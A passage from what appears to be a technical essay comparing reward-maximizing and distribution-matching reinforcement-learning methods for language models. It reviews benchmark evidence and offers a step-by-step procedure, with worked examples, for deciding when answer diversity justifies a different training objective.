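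One of the study's examples shows what such a cluster might contain. A brand gives a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is poor. Zhang and colleagues print two answers each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers weigh the same two options and recommend some version of an honest but constructive review combined with private feedback to the brand.

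Either the rubric accepts only this advice, or it accepts several kinds and the trained models all give this one. A small search could distinguish the two. We could ask a model to answer the blogger's dilemma under each of the five frameworks in the Theory part, group the answers by what they tell the blogger to do, and score them with the original rubric. Advice not to publish any review, for example, might score just as well. If three different recommendations scored within the tolerance, the rubric would accept at least three modes, even if every trained model gave the same recommendation.

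A rubric can also make good answers look alike. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain. If a rubric rewards ten considerations, an answer has to mention all ten to get full marks. The top-scoring answers will then share most of their content and sit close together on a map, even if the rubric accepts opposite recommendations.

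*Rubric Dropout* (2026) provides some evidence that fixed rubrics narrow what models write. It leaves out random criteria during training, usually 30% to 50% of them, and scores the final model on the full rubric. This improved quality on unfamiliar prompts without lowering the reward on familiar ones, and the paper reports that it also promotes more varied answers. Some of the concentration on moral dilemmas could therefore come from how the reward is built. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current reward construction and plan to study other definitions.

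### Results on mathematics and code

The evidence for distribution matching comes mainly from mathematics and programming. Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, but not with DAPO. *GFlowRL* reports a simplified version of the method against the same baselines:

| Test | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter model | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
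| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1403 | 1314 | 1549 | 1646 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 82.3% | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.9% |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the smaller model, it did worse than GRPO on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, scoring 54.5% against 64.5%. GFlowRL's lead over GRPO shrank on stronger models, to 2.5 points with a 30-billion-parameter model and about 1 point with a 235-billion-parameter one, although in the larger comparison GFlowRL had only 30 training steps and GRPO had 100.

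The number of solution methods can't be what decided whether FlowRL won, because its lead almost disappeared in a second comparison on problems with just as many methods. The original gains look like the opposite of the moral reasoning result, since mathematics problems have many solution methods and distribution matching wins on them. *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) reran the comparison with the same base model, source of training problems and six benchmarks, but added two of DAPO's changes (the higher limit and the replacement of uninformative prompts). GRPO and FlowRL both averaged 37.28%. On code, FlowRL's lead in Codeforces rating shrank from 236 points to 9.

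Much of the performance depends on technical details. FlowRL corrects for training on answers from a slightly older version of the policy. Without that correction, its average mathematics score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. GFlowRL limits the influence of extreme answers, and removing this limit reduced its 8.4-point lead over GRPO by 3.9 points.

*GFlowRL* also replaced FlowRL's learned normalizer with random noise, and the average rose slightly, to 36.2%. The paper infers that FlowRL's gains can't come from the normalization. That seems right, but distribution matching may still have contributed. A number that doesn't depend on the answer roughly cancels out of the average update when the answers come from the current policy, so replacing the normalizer with noise should do little harm whether or not distribution matching helps.

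Better evidence about matching comes from small tests with a known target. Li and Li gave a policy 50 options, with the good ones in three groups, and added a penalty to GRPO so that it had the same best policy as their own distribution-matching method. GRPO still concentrated on a single option, FlowRL partly matched the target, and their method recovered all three groups. On the mathematics benchmarks, their method averaged 40.1%, nearly three points above both GRPO and FlowRL. Distribution matching can therefore help, but the result depends on the method, and accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't measure how many ways of solving a problem the policy retains.

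### When tempering stops helping

Oh and colleagues offer different evidence, about the shape of the reward. In their image-counting test, described earlier, the average error across all prompts was 1.34 with linked chains and 1.61 with the best of four separate chains. When they switched to a reward that scores only how attractive an image is, linked chains reached 6.979 and the better of two methods with separate chains reached 6.968, which is practically no gain.

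Their explanation is that the counting reward has many narrow peaks with low scores between them, whereas the attractiveness reward has mostly one broad peak, which separate chains can reach without help. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of peaks while holding everything else fixed.

A single peak can contain a huge number of modes. The attractiveness scorer ignores the prompt, so a cat on a windowsill and a snowy mountain may both score well, and most people would call those different images. Knowing whether low-scoring gaps separate good answers helps us choose a search method, but we can't use it to work out how many different answers there are or whether anyone wants more than one.

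### A decision procedure

The choice of objective depends on the count together with what a second answer is worth, how the model already divides its answers, and how much accuracy the extra variety costs. It makes sense to consider them in an order that puts the cheap questions first:

1. Decide what a second accepted answer would be for, and choose a rule of sameness that fits that use. If there is no use for one, keep whichever method is most accurate.
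2. Search for accepted answers that differ under the rule, and check a sample by hand.
3. Measure how often the reference model and the current policy produce each of them.
4. Try to get the missing answers by changing the prompts or the sampling.
5. If that isn't enough, train small pilots with different objectives and compare how well they serve the intended use.

Many projects can stop at the first step. The following three cases show how the later steps work.

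### One answer with many wordings

Suppose a model reads invoices and reports the total due. "40 euros" and "The total comes to 40 euros" are different strings, but the accounting program reads only the amount. If a search finds a hundred accepted strings that all give this amount, it has found one mode.

Reward maximization is the natural choice here. A method that spreads probability evenly over texts would produce more varied phrasing, which the accounting program discards, and a method that balances modes has nothing to balance. Distribution matching could still be more accurate, as it sometimes is in mathematics, but then accuracy is the reason to choose it. Training time also matters. FlowRL was among the slowest methods in Li and Li's measurements of computing time per token, because it has to query the reference model and train an extra network. Their own method took about as much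 time as GRPO.

The answer changes if variety in wording is useful. A team that wants realistic invoice replies to train another model would treat different phrasings as different modes, so the same prompt would belong with the third case below.

### Several answers, any of which will do

A university needs one exam timetable without clashes. A solver counts 5,000 valid timetables, and the registrar will use whichever arrives first. The other 4,999 have no value, so reward maximization is fine even though the count is large. Variety could even be a nuisance if someone reruns the program and gets a different timetable.

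One of two reasons to look a little further is that variety during training can improve accuracy, even if nobody needs the variety afterwards. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that adding replay of stored modes to a reward-maximizing method produced more groups of sampled answers with both successes and failures, which the method needs in order to learn. A pilot would show whether this helps on timetables.

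The other reason is that the reward function may omit something people care about. Some of the valid timetables might give students three exams in a day. If that matters, the registrar should add it to the score, because spreading probability over all 5,000 timetables would make the bad ones more common. d'Aliberti and colleagues similarly warn that a distinct solution can be risky or costly even if it passes the verifier, and that the number of modes doesn't measure their worth. The reference model's probabilities may also carry useful information, which is lost when all accepted modes are made equally likely. For example, a model trained on human writing will tend to give higher probability to lunches that people actually eat.

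### Several answers and a use for more than one

Now suppose an app suggests lunches, the verifier accepts 18, and any given lunch appeals to a particular diner with probability one half. A diner who dislikes a lunch will dislike it again if the app repeats it. The table compares three policies by the chance that the diner gets at least one lunch that is both correct and appealing:

| Policy | Accuracy | One lunch shown | Three lunches shown |
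|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same lunch | 98% | 49% | 50% |
| One lunch at 90%, the other 17 sharing 10% | 98% | 49% | 57% |
| All 18 equally often | 90% | 45% | 82% |

The verifier accepts 18 lunches in every row. For a diner who sees one lunch, the even policy is the worst of the three, because it is less accurate and the diner can't see its variety. For a diner who sees three, it is far better, and would still match the first policy if its accuracy fell to about 42%. In a mix of these diners, the even policy does better overall than the first when more than about 11% of them see three lunches.

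In these figures, an incorrect lunch counts as useless but harmless. If an incorrect lunch might contain nuts, a drop in accuracy from 98% to 90% would be unacceptable unless the app ran the verifier again before showing a lunch.

Penalized reward maximization and FlowRL both roughly keep the reference model's shares. If the reference model favours one lunch as strongly as in the middle row, most diners would still see the same lunch three times after perfect training. Someone who wants the result in the third row needs a method that balances modes. If the reference model already uses many lunches fairly evenly, a stronger reference penalty may be enough, as it was on two of ModeBench's tasks.

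Retraining may not be necessary. The app could keep the first policy and ask it for three lunches with different ingredients. If each were correct 90% of the time, the chance of an appealing one would be 83%, slightly higher than with the even policy, which sometimes repeats itself. Other easy options are shuffling the list of ingredients, raising the temperature or using a second model, though the earlier results suggest that the last two add only a little. For a prompt that comes up every day, the app could run a long search once and store the lunches.

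Prompting uses extra compute on every request, whereas training uses a large amount once. Training makes more sense when the prompts are always new, the volume is high, or the model doesn't reliably follow requests for a different answer.

A varied policy can also be the better choice when constraints change, for example if the eggs run out after the app has made its suggestions. In the option-removal test described earlier, d'Aliberti and colleagues also examined cases where none of the eight saved answers still worked. In those cases, models trained with replay found a new valid answer in fewer further attempts than models with ordinary training, even when the latter sampled at a tuned temperature. This suggests that temperature is not always a full substitute for replay training, at least for the small models in that study.

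Variety also helps later selection, but only if the later check can catch mistakes that the reward function misses and recognize the better answer. A laboratory that tests eight nearly identical molecules may see all eight fail for the same reason. The gains from combining varied mathematics solutions, described earlier, are another example of the value of variety.

A pilot should use the same additional techniques with both objectives, unlike the comparison of DAPO with FlowRL, where the objective was only one of several differences. It should also use a fixed measure of benefit, such as the chance that one of three lunches appeals, because a raw diversity score can rise when the model makes more varied mistakes. With several training runs per method, the developer can see whether the difference between methods is larger than the variation between runs.

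### Allowing for an uncertain count

The exact count often matters less than it seems. Take a policy that is right 90% of the time and uses all the accepted lunches equally often. If three lunches are shown, the chance that at least one is correct and appealing depends on the number of accepted lunches as follows:

| Accepted lunches | Chance that one of three appeals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
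| 3 | 72% |
| 18 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

Going from one lunch to three adds 22 percentage points, and going from 18 to 1,000 adds fewer than two. Once a search has found a handful of good lunches, it is clear that variety could help, and there is little reason to spend more effort estimating the total. More distinct answers are needed when more will be used, so a laboratory that plans to test 100 molecules would care a great deal whether there were 18 or 1,000.

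The right figure to use is a lower bound from search, corrected for verifier errors. If a search finds 12 lunches and an audit of all 12 rejects three, the bound is nine. A low total from statistical extrapolation is a poor reason to give up on variety, because it may only reflect a collapsed policy.

The bound should then support the same choice under a different rule for which answers count as the same. Suppose the nine lunches fall into four groups by main source of protein. A diner who sees three lunches can get three different ones under either rule, so the case for variety stands. If all nine were lentil dishes, grouping by protein would give one mode, and the decision would depend on whether diners see lentil soup and lentil salad as real alternatives. We would have to show some diners both to find out, because drawing another thousand lunches wouldn't help. The same check applies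 to the tolerance when the scores are graded.

A search that finds only one mode is the hardest result to use, because the search may have been too weak to find others. If a second answer would be worth little, the developer can use reward maximization and accept the risk of missing one. If it would be worth a lot, the developer can search again with a different model or with prompts that rule out the known answer, which usually takes much less compute than a training run. Saving a copy of the reference model also limits the damage from a wrong decision, because the copy can still produce answers that training may have made very rare.
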